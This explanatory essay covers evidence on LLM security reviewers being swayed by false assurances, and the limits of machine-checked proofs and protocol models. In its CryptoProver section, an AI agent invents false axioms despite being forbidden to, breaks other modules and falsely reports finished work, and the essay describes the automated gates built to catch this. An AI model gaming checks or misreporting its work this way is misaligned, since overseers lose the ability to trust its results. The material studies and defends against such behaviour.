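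The averages also don't show direction, and some models shifted in the unexpected one. GPT-5.2 found more vulnerabilities in C and C++ code when the prompt credited it to a security expert, and fewer when an earlier analysis had marked it vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 12 vulnerabilities with the junior developer's name that it missed with the expert's, and 15 the other way round. These differences nearly cancelled out, which made the model look almost unaffected by the expert's reputation.

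Explicit verdicts affected Claude's reviews more than hints did. Its vulnerability detection rate fell 12 points when Claude was told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, but only 2 points when it was told that the code had passed its pre-merge checks.

Framing was the only factor that pushed every model in the expected direction. In C and C++, the remark about keeping development moving cut detection by 25 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference. Perhaps the task of looking for vulnerabilities already implies that they are serious, whereas the harm from delays is a new consideration.

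When models were asked to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", detection was 3.5 points lower than with a neutral prompt. When they were asked to find violations of the same guidelines, it was 16 points higher than with the neutral prompt. Compliance work tends to use the first kind of question because auditors' forms ask whether the code meets a standard. A team that copies that question into the prompt can expect to find about 20 fewer of every 100 vulnerabilities than a team that asks for violations. Most of this difference comes from the benefit of asking for violations.

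But asking for violations also raised the share of fixed functions that the models wrongly flagged by about 18 points, nearly as much as it raised detection. The same thing happened throughout the study. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob, because the wording makes a model more or less likely to call code vulnerable without making it any better at identifying which code is.

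Across the 48 combinations of model and wording tested on C and C++, each extra percentage point in the detection rate came with almost exactly one extra percentage point in the false alarm rate. Between 49% and 55% of the functions that the models flagged were vulnerable. In a collection where half the functions are vulnerable, flagging functions at random would be right about 50% of the time.

These models could barely tell a vulnerable function from its fixed partner, so a "compliant" verdict from such a model carries little information, whichever question it is asked. Asking for violations is still the better default where a missed vulnerability does far more harm than a false alarm, but it will likely produce many more alarms to sort through, some with invented reasons. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 called a vulnerable function safe under the neutral prompt but flagged it when told that an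 expert had written it. It named the actual flaw in only two of these cases and was clearly wrong in five.

Taking such information into account may not always be a mistake. An earlier analysis is evidence, and junior developers may well make more errors. Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection of sound code should find nothing, so false alarms shouldn't rise. That is persuasive for a reviewer who can settle the question by reading the code. A reviewer who can't might reasonably lean towards the earlier verdict, which would also make detections and false alarms rise or fall together.

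If a model approves a function partly because an analyser already did, its approval is not an independent second opinion. A team that counts two approvals has counted the analyser twice, because the analyser's errors and assumptions are in both verdicts.

### Comments that changed very little

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and had eight models review them with and without misleading comments. The comments referred, for example, to earlier security reviews or to protection elsewhere in the system. Without the comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, and the three open models found 53% to 72%. The misleading comments changed these rates by at most 5 percentage points in either direction,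 and none of the changes was statistically significant.

One of the comments, that a gateway validates the input before it reaches the code, resembles the README's claim about the file function. The models mostly reported vulnerabilities despite such comments. However, Thornton counted every report as correct and did not measure false alarms. If the gateway had existed and worked, a report that ignored it might have been a false alarm. The experiment shows that models can disregard an unverified assurance, but not that they can tell when to rely on one.

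This result probably differs from those of the other two studies for several reasons. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained a flaw that ordinary static analysers can find. Shahriar and colleagues found that reputation and earlier verdicts had less effect for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern than for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state. The average effect of reputation was 9 points for the first kind and 17 for the second. If a model recognises a flaw 95% of the time, there are few uncertain cases that a comment could influence.

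The form of the assurance may also matter. Thornton's assurances were comments in the code under review, and programmers' comments are often wrong. Liu and Gao presented theirs as output from an analysis that was "exact for this function's code", and a model has more reason to believe a precise tool than a comment.

Chance could also hide an effect in the weaker models. With the comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 vulnerabilities that it had found without them, and found 11 that it had missed. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so these results do not rule out a loss like the 8 points Liu and Gao found for deepseek-chat in their pooled data. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 is much firmer, because only one of its 100 verdicts changed.

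Thornton scored the answers by searching for keywords, so an answer that merely repeated a comment's wording could count as a detection. A small audit of the more elaborate comments found this in one of 14 answers.

The same misleading comment caused several models to miss the flaw in only one program, where the flaw was in a multi-step authorisation process. One case proves little, but claims about other parts of the system are most believable with this kind of flaw. Telling the models to treat all comments as untrusted reduced the detections lost to misleading comments from 14 to 4. This looks better than Liu and Gao's results with instructions, though the numbers are small.

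The most effective defence in Thornton's tests was to run static analysers first and ask the model to verify their findings, which recovered 27 of 57 missed detections. This is compatible with Liu and Gao's finding that true notes barely helped, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw, and Thornton's notes named the suspected flaw outright. Models already check notes that warn of a flaw.

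Misleading descriptions of proposed changes have also hidden real flaws from AI reviewers, according to other research that Liu and Gao cite.

### False premises outside security

Researchers have also studied how models respond to false statements in ordinary questions. The response depends largely on whether the question is about the false statement itself.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with false statements made from exam questions. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned it while asking for study resources or academic papers. Models generally objected less in these indirect requests, and less still when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. They objected in 65.3% of answers to the indirect requests. In 29.4% of the answers, they mixed objection with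 agreement, usually agreeing first. A study with 300 people suggests that such answers may fail to correct a reader's mistake.

A security review is usually an indirect request, because the developer asks whether the function is safe and mentions the service in front of it only as background. Mixed answers are also a concern. If a review opens by praising the project's access control and raises a doubt only in the fourth paragraph, a busy developer may never reach it.

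*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found the same pattern in Minerva-7B, a small language model. The researchers kept the fact and the question constant and changed only how they presented the falsehood. The model went along with the falsehood when it was built into the question, as in asking how many people live in "London, capital of France", but not when the researchers stated it openly and then asked for the truth.

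Models can handle a doubtful statement well when it is a suggested answer to the question itself. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules that specify which versions of a software package a program accepts. For 61 of the hardest questions, *SemVerBench* added a tentative hint. A correct hint raised a Claude Sonnet model's score from 67% to 97%, while an incorrect one typically changed no more than two answers. Liu and Gao found the reverse, with true notes hardly helping and false ones doing harm. But a *SemVerBench* hint is a proposed answer, so a model checks it by working on the question. The hint was also hedged, unlike an analyser's flat statement that line 12 contains a check.

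Models also differ widely in how often they object. Arena, a company that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench, a test of 100 nonsensical questions written in plausible professional language. Software is one of its five subject areas. Across 88 configurations, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and GPT-5.4 reached 48%. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help, and it made the results worse for several model families. This may be because reasoning training rewards models for solving the problem they are given, so they use the extra reasoning to answer the question rather than to doubt it.

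*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a small model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, at least 42 percentage points more than comparable models. It wrongly declined fewer than 1% of the ordinary questions, so it wasn't answering everything badly.

The scoring in these tests doesn't quite fit security work. BullshitBench gives its top grade only when a model identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage, but a security reviewer who refused to look at the file function until someone had proved that the service existed would be useless. "Secure if the service checks permissions, which I cannot see" would be a very good answer, but it falls closer to the middle category, for models that object and carry on. The tests also use premises that are wrong everywhere, such as nonsense or the claim that London is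 the capital of France, whereas a claim that the service checks permissions may be true for one company and false for another.

### Competing explanations

Liu and Gao think their result comes mainly from where models look. In their explanation, a model searches for the problem when it is warned that something is missing, but stops searching when it is assured that the work has been done. The separate claim-checking task supports this. When deepseek-chat had to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could refute most of the assurances that it let pass in ordinary reviews. Psychologists have long observed a similar over-reliance in people who work with automated aids.

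But false assurances are also somewhat harder to refute. A model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no such check exists on any path to the operation. Liu and Gao looked at 57 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions that had both kinds of false note. In the checking task, deepseek-chat refuted all the false alarms for 48 of the fixed functions, but all the false assurances for only 36 of the vulnerable ones. Some of the asymmetry therefore comes from difficulty rather than neglect, and their experiment cannot fully separate the two.

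Another possibility is sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whatever people tell them. On its own, this doesn't explain the pattern, because an agreeable model should accept an alarm as readily as an assurance. Liu and Gao suggest a narrower version, in which models agree most readily with statements that leave them less to do. According to the subtitle of *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), pleasing a user and trusting a source also "are not interchangeable". If so, training a model to contradict its user more often might do little to reduce its trust in an analyser.

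Another possible explanation is that reassuring words make models less likely to flag code and alarming words make them more likely to. But then false assurances and false alarms should have had similar effects in Liu and Gao's experiment, and they did not. The two studies may both be right about their own material. A model has no way to check whether a senior engineer wrote a function, so that information can only make it more or less likely to flag the code. It can check a claim about line 12, so the effect of that claim depends on whether the model checks it.

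### Isolated functions and older models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2026) examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. Nearly half generalised their findings to models they had not tested, and about a third had results that could depend on the exact wording of their prompts.

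Generalising would be a particular mistake here because Liu and Gao tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and Shahriar and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 can respond to an earlier verdict in the opposite way from most other models. Even versions of the same model can differ. Evertz and colleagues found that one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave away a secret in 5% of their attacks and another did so in 16%. Liu and Gao also used only one wording for each condition, while Shahriar and colleagues used two for each factor, which gives some protection against quirks of phrasing.

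Some changes in a verdict are noise. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), researchers asked for a second review in 167 cases where an AI reviewer had rejected a correct program. In 28 of them, the reviewer then accepted the program, although nothing had changed. Such random reversals should roughly cancel out when researchers compare many functions under two conditions, but they are a serious problem for a developer who asks once about one function and treats the answer as settled.

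Memorised answers are a smaller worry. Both Liu and Gao and Shahriar and colleagues used PrimeVul, which is public, so models might have seen its functions in training. Evertz and colleagues asked seven models to complete 100 commit messages (developers' notes on their changes) and 100 functions from PrimeVul, and the models reproduced none of them, though those models are older than most of the ones in the experiments. Still, a memorised function would be equally familiar whatever the notes beside it said, so memory could hardly explain a difference between conditions.

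These studies are limited evidence about today's reviewers, because AI companies have released stronger models since most of the tests, and the newer models may look more closely without being told to. Liu and Gao ran most of their models with reasoning switched off, and Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words. Both choices probably made careful checking less likely. Still, the BullshitBench results are a reason not to assume that extra reasoning solves the problem.

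The largest limit of the three code experiments is that they gave models a short piece of code without the program around it. The right verdict on such code often depends on callers that the model never sees. This setup suits a test of claims about line 12, but it gives a model no way to check a claim about another component, so the experiments cannot show whether it would check if it could. A reviewing agent that can search a whole repository might check such a claim by reading the code of the service in front of the file function, if that code is in the repository and is the version actually running.

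## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave outside

Reassuring comments can sway a language model but not a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier steps. If the checker accepts a proof that some code meets its specification, it shouldn't matter whether an expert or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof. Proofs are therefore an attractive alternative to an AI reviewer's opinion, and AI has made them much cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

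A proof can settle whether code meets the specification, S. It does not reduce uncertainty about W, the assumptions about the code's surroundings, and it introduces some premises of its own.

### What a proof checker accepts

Verus, for example, is a checker for the programming language Rust. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a programmer adds two kinds of clause to a function. A "requires" clause states what must be true when the function starts, and an "ensures" clause states what will be true when it finishes. Together they form the specification. Verus turns the code and the clauses into logical formulas and passes these to a solver, a program that searches for a proof. When the solver gets stuck, the programmer supplies intermediate results, called lemmas.

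The file function's "ensures" clause could be that it returns the file with the given identifier. The programmer could add a "requires" clause that the service in front has approved the request. Verus would then reject any code it checks that calls the function without establishing approval. But the compiler leaves these clauses out of the finished program, so if the colleague who added the mobile app's route never ran Verus on it, that route could still call the function without approval, and the proof about the function would remain valid.

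Proofs also use axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. Some axioms are ordinary mathematics, while others describe something the checker cannot examine, such as a function in another programming language. In an unfinished proof, the programmer can write "admit" where a step is missing, and Verus will accept the claim anyway. What the checker establishes is therefore

axioms, code ⊢ S

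A machine-checked proof is a claim that the code, as the checker models it, meets its specification. To conclude that the running program also meets it, one has to trust the checker, the compiler, the hardware, and the runtime (the supporting code that handles tasks such as reserving memory). Together, these make up the trusted computing base.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through this list for CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers used a proof checker called Coq to prove that the programs it produces behave as their source code prescribes. CompCert also uses some ordinary code that nobody proved correct, and Monniaux and Boulmé give small examples of how axioms about such code can go wrong.

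Suppose a programmer wants an axiom that some outside constant is a natural number below 10, but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the axiom contradicts basic arithmetic. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the programmer can now prove any program correct. A simple precaution is to first prove that such a number exists, which is easy for 10 and impossible for 0.

Suppose the programmer types 10 correctly, but the outside constant is 11. The axiom causes no contradiction and passes the precaution. Coq accepts the proof, but the program can still reach a state that the proof ruled out. Coq can't detect this because the constant is outside it. CompCert avoids axioms about how outside functions behave, which is safer than trying to get them all right.

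Some recent projects take the compiler out of the trusted computing base by proving properties of machine code directly. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for the main software library of the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor's instructions. People have to trust those specifications and rules, but they don't need to read the proof because software checks it.

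That is an excellent ratio, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully, and a mistake in the rules for one instruction could affect every proof that uses that instruction. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models, takes a similar approach with six instruction sets, so it needs six processor descriptions to be accurate.

### Invented axioms in a cryptographic library

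When whoever writes a proof can also add axioms, it matters a great deal who writes it. Sun and colleagues discovered this while building CryptoProver, a system in which an AI agent writes Verus proofs for cryptographic libraries. They tested it on curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. People had already verified this library, so the researchers replaced the existing proofs with 1,178 gaps and left the code, specifications and axioms unchanged.

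An early version of CryptoProver worked on the gaps for a total of 52 hours, at a cost of $1,452, and reported closing 97.1% of the library's proof obligations. Sun and colleagues then audited the whole library by hand and found that eleven of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. The eleventh was true, but the agent hadn't proved it. Five other proofs passed in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

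Verus worked correctly throughout. It checked each proof against the axioms it was given, some of which came from the agent.

All eleven axioms described the output of a calculation without tying it to the input. The most extreme one concerned compression, which turns a point on a curve into a short string of bytes. It had no "requires" clause, and under it, any bytes counted as the correct compression of any point. The agent could therefore "prove" the compression function correct without considering what it did, and the same proof would have worked for a function that returned random bytes.

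The agent's prompt forbade new axioms, broken modules, and changes to the specification, but the system automatically checked for violations of only the last rule. Over 451 rounds of work, the specification never changed, while the agent broke both of the other rules. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is an automatic check that enforces a rule.

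This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the rules forbade different things and the agent may have had less to gain from changing the specification. Session length also mattered. Every invented axiom that the researchers traced came from a long session, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record of work. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven properties for $45. An earlier attempt to make it prove the axioms as originally written failed, as it should have, because ten were false.

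CryptoProver now has eight gates, including the original check on the specification.

| Gate | What the system rejects |
|---|---|
| Admit count | A round of work that leaves as many gaps as before |
| Axiom drift | Any new axiom |
| Specification drift | Any change to the specification that the agent is supposed to prove |
| Sibling check | Work that causes an edited file or the surrounding module to fail |
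| Tooling drift | Changes to the checker's settings or to CryptoProver's own tools |
| History recovery | Attempts to read the original proofs from the project's history |
| Frozen edit | Changes to files that the researchers have put off limits |
| Forbidden construct | New commands that make Verus accept a claim without a proof |

The system accepts the agent's work only if Verus passes, no gaps remain and none of the gates finds a violation. It ignores the agent's own claims of success. The gates partly depend on one another. For example, the axiom gate compares only the names of axioms, so on its own it would miss a change to what an existing axiom states. In the main experiment, the researchers also froze the files containing the axioms, which prevented such changes.

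The task in that experiment was harder. The code, the top-level specifications and a trusted library of mathematical facts were fixed, and the agent had to write all the specifications and proofs in between. With Claude Fable 5 as the agent's model, CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. A fresh run of Verus confirmed 2,031 checks with no errors. The result used 48 axioms, all from the trusted library.

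An agent that writes intermediate specifications would gain nothing by making them trivial, because trivial ones wouldn't help to prove the fixed specifications at the top. At one point the agent wrote a false intermediate specification, which it corrected after Verus confirmed a counterexample.

Sun and colleagues also gave the task to the same model without CryptoProver's gates and tools. The model stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and wrongly reported that it had finished. The library still had five compiler errors and two verification errors. The last completed checks had covered only individual modules, and the model quit while a check of the whole library was still running.

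The researchers ran each of these experiments once, so the times and costs are examples rather than averages. Claude Opus 4.8 also completed the task with CryptoProver, but needed 62.3 hours and $857. The developers who first verified the library reported that it took three people five months. That isn't directly comparable with the 11.4 hours, because people had already given the agent the specifications, the trusted library and the order in which to work.

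The finished proof shows that the library computes what its specifications require. Sun and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the cryptography is secure, that the specifications are adequate, or that the library resists side-channel attacks. In one such attack, someone measures how long a calculation takes and uses the timing to learn about the secret key. A function can leak the key this way even if it always returns the right answer.

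A proof can also cover only one of several versions of the same code. CryptoProver verified a library's portable implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes for $4.14, but not the library's faster versions, which use special processor instructions. On a computer that selects one of the faster versions, the user runs code that the proof doesn't cover.

Similarly, the gates catch only the kinds of cheating that the researchers thought of, and the researchers knew of most of these because an earlier agent had cheated that way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other kinds.

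### A compression library written and proved by agents

lean-zip is a data compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for any data x smaller than a gigabyte. No amount of testing could establish this for every such x.

Even so, two functions that simply copied their input would satisfy the theorem, although they would compress nothing. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, so it doesn't determine what happens when an attacker sends a file that no compression program would produce. lean-zip has further theorems about the compression format and checksums, but they don't cover the whole library.

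To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a blogger tested how robust the library is. Before giving the code to a Claude agent, the blogger deleted all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn about the proofs and give up early. This was probably wise, because models readily accept assurances from a program analyser.

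The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. It set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in other compression software.

None of this produced a memory error in lean-zip's own code. Memory errors have caused serious vulnerabilities in compression libraries for decades, so this is an impressive result. The agent did find two other bugs:

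- The Lean runtime contained a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. When a program asked for an extremely large amount of memory, the calculation of the size wrapped round to a small number, and the runtime reserved far too little. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that point, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.
- lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files, trusted the file size stated in the header. A tiny file that claimed to be enormous made the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash. An attacker could use this for denial of service.

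The first bug is in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted computing base. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works, and the bug could affect any Lean program that handles arrays of bytes. The second bug is an ordinary flaw in unverified code, since the agents had proved nothing about the archive parser.

A proof about one component can also protect users from a bug in another. Here, a file could trigger the overflow because the parser passed on the stated size without checking it. If the agents had proved that the parser never requests more data than the file contains, the crash would have been impossible, and a ZIP file could not have triggered the overflow in this way.

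The theorems only partly explain the absence of memory errors. Lean's design prevents most such errors in ordinary Lean code, even when no one has proved theorems about it. The archive parser had no theorems and no memory errors of its own. The experiment was also much better at detecting crashes than wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence about whether lean-zip always decompresses files correctly, and one has to rely on the proofs for that.

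*To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* compares the result to a 2011 study of CompCert by Yang and colleagues, who found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

The most contentious recent case concerns verification in general, not AI-written proofs. libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, and hpke-rs is a related library for encrypting messages. According to Symbolic Software (2026), cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's firm, the developers marketed libcrux as a library that "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi's current texts attribute the libraries to CE Labs, which split off from Cryspen in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

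*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in code that no proof covered. One of the nine, an error in the order in which the software reads bytes, caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another was a counter that could return to zero after reaching its maximum, causing the software to reuse a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The other four vulnerabilities were in the specifications and proofs.

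Cryspen replied after Kobeissi published the first findings but before he published those four. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that a verified library can still have bugs, and that its guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users also have to trust the proof checker, the compilers and any system libraries. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and added that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Cryspen also began revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

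Bhargavan supports this with the record of HACL\*, an older library with 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, about 1% of the total. This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it, though experts sometimes get specifications wrong.

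Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* answered with three bugs in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits by rounding, and later expands them again. For a shortened number y, the standard's formula for expanding is

⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Cryspen's specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1). That constant is correct in the formula for shortening, which came just before it, and somebody had apparently copied it. With d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0, but the specification gave 832.

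Symbolic Software wrote that the specification was wrong for every input, which is a slight exaggeration because both formulas give 0 for some inputs, for example d = 11 and y = 0. But the error was real and had been in the specification since its first version. The code that users ran had the right constant.

The checker would have exposed the mismatch if anyone had completed the proof that this code met this specification, but the developers had set it to accept the relevant module without a full proof. The same setting hid a second error. The specification for encryption left out a conversion and added numbers in two incompatible representations, though the code was again correct.

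The third bug was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, fit into a single bit. By default, the build accepted slow proofs without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever turned the checks on. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

The fourth bug was in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. According to Kobeissi, some proofs about a faster version of the code were unsound because the specification of multiplication was wrong.

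Whether Bhargavan's statement about verified code was wrong depends partly on what "verified" means. In the first two cases the executable code was right, and a proof that nobody has checked doesn't verify anything. But this defence concedes that a proof went unchecked, which matters more, because a customer who read "fully verified" in the documentation would have believed that someone had checked it.

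The nine bugs in unverified code did more direct harm than at least the first three of the others, which mainly weakened the reasons for trusting code that happened to be correct. Cryspen's experts and the AI agent in CryptoProver's first attempt both produced false statements that a checker accepted. The agent declared them as axioms, while the experts left a proof unchecked. The experts' errors look like honest copying mistakes, but a "verified" label gives the same false assurance either way.

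Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented what the proofs covered and in whether they ran those proofs automatically. Kobeissi's firm sells security audits and has been in an open dispute with Cryspen, so the paper's tone calls for some caution, but anyone can recalculate the formula for ML-KEM.

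### Bugs in the checker

Lean and Coq reduce the amount of code people have to trust by checking every completed proof with a small program called the kernel. Errors in the rest of the system can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean (2026) also has several independently written kernels, and if two of them disagree, at least one has a bug.

In the summer of 2026, researchers found several ways to make Lean's main kernel accept a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers of Lean (2026) released a fix on July 22. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers. It relied on another missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because that checker had an unrelated bug, according to the developers' account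 quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

Lean (2026) advised anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update both checkers. In August, Lean (2026) received fixes for several more such bugs, some of which mattered only if a malicious program ran alongside the kernel.

Other bugs arise outside the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a short, bogus proof that the security company Trail of Bits built by exploiting a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text function and the compiled version. The proof used a feature that adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included an extra one, so a careful reader could have spotted the trick.

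These bugs are rare and cast little doubt on ordinary proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé reported that Coq had averaged about one critical bug a year, and argued that nobody was likely to exploit one by accident. They assumed, reasonably for 2022, that CompCert's developers would not try to deceive the checker.

That assumption is less safe when the author is an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something. CryptoProver's agent invented axioms that its instructions forbade, and the bogus Collatz disproof used bugs in two different checkers. Independent checkers are still a strong defence, because a false proof has to get past all of them, but they now need to withstand a deliberate search for their bugs.

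### Protocols proved secure in a model

Proofs about protocols often leave out the code. Researchers model the protocol's messages mathematically, state what the attacker can do, and prove that certain things cannot happen in that model.

WPA2, which has protected most of the world's Wi-Fi networks, is a famous example of what such a model can leave out. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as the handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues published a proof that the handshake was secure, meaning roughly that the key stays secret and each side can be sure of the other's identity.

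In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still undermine the encryption. After the handshake, a device installs the key, meaning it starts using the key to encrypt data. The standard allowed a device to install the same key more than once, and each time the device reset the counter that supplied its nonces. The nonces then repeated, as in hpke-rs, and an attacker could decrypt some of the traffic.

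The proof contained no mistake. The key stayed secret, and both sides had the right identities. But the model ended before the device installed the key, so it could not represent a device installing a key twice. Keeping users' traffic private also required devices to install each key only once, and software updates ensured that they did. In 2020, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a proof for the repaired protocol using a more detailed model that included nonces and key installation.

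In 2016, a reviewer could have truthfully written that researchers had proved the WPA2 handshake secure, and most readers would have concluded that WPA2 was secure. Finding the gap would have required comparing the model with the standard and asking what happens to the key after the handshake. Proofs that extend to the running code leave less room for such gaps. Chaudhuri and colleagues connected security guarantees for Signal's protocol to its unmodified code, though their specifications still have to describe the right guarantees.

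Even a complete model of a protocol usually assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. Nobody knows how to prove this, and cryptographers believe it mainly because many capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, lost part of that support in July 2026. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

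Earlier work had proved that an attack on HAWK would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in its mathematical structure. No one knew whether this could be done until Claude found such a symmetry. For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original security, which would remove much of its appeal. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

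The attack would not have invalidated a machine-checked proof that a program implements HAWK correctly, because the proof would have concerned S, while the difficulty of the mathematical problem belongs to W.

Premises of this kind deserve more trust the harder people have tried to refute them. Claude also worked on AES, a cipher that experts have studied since before it became a US standard in 2001, but only sped up an existing attack on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. According to Anthropic, the faster attack is still completely impractical.

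## Configuration and deployment outside the reviewed code

Reviews and proofs of a program usually leave out its settings and the outside services it depends on. The people who deploy the program choose these, sometimes long after the reviewers have finished. On April 18, 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, even though its audited code worked as designed. An AI audit twelve days earlier had reportedly noted that the decisive setting was undisclosed, yet it rated the project a medium risk.

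### What a bridge takes on trust

KelpDAO, or Kelp, issues the token rsETH to people who deposit ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. People also use rsETH on other blockchains, such as Unichain, but Ethereum has no record of what happens there, so a cross-chain bridge carries messages between the blockchains. On each blockchain, the bridge has a smart contract, a program stored there that holds and moves tokens according to fixed rules.

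Kelp's contract on Ethereum holds a large reserve of rsETH in escrow to back the rsETH used on other blockchains. When someone gives up 10 rsETH on Unichain, a message goes to Ethereum, and the contract releases 10 rsETH from escrow. Since the contract can't read data from Unichain, something else has to confirm that the message is true.

Kelp's bridge ran on LayerZero, a messaging system that relies on verifiers to check messages sent between blockchains. A verifier reads the other blockchain through servers called nodes and signs the messages it finds genuine. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) explains that each application chooses its own verifiers. If it requires two, both must sign the same message before the contract will act on it. Kelp required only one, which was run by the company behind LayerZero.

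In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification (S) is that the contract releases tokens once every required verifier has signed. The requirement (R) is that it releases them only when someone has given up the same number elsewhere. S guarantees R only if the assumptions about the world (W) include that the required verifiers never all sign the same false message. If only one verifier is required, that verifier must never sign a false message.

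Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of deceiving any one verifier in a year. If two verifiers fail independently, the chance of deceiving both is 0.01%. But if both read Unichain through the same nodes, an attacker who controls those nodes deceives both at once, and the chance is still close to 1%.

### The theft

The attackers broke into LayerZero's systems, not Kelp's. The security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant investigated for LayerZero and attributed the attack to North Korea. It took six weeks:

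- **March 6:** The attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading a malicious code repository. It installed malware that collected the developer's session keys, which prove to a server that someone has already logged in.
- **March 30 to April 16:** They used these keys to explore LayerZero's cloud systems.
- **April 16 to 18:** They altered the running software on two of the nodes that the verifier used. The nodes now gave the verifier false answers and LayerZero's monitoring tools true ones.
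- **April 18, 16:30 UTC:** They flooded the outside nodes with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two altered ones.
- **April 18, 17:35 UTC:** The verifier signed a message about a transfer from Unichain that had never happened, and Kelp's contract released 116,500 rsETH.

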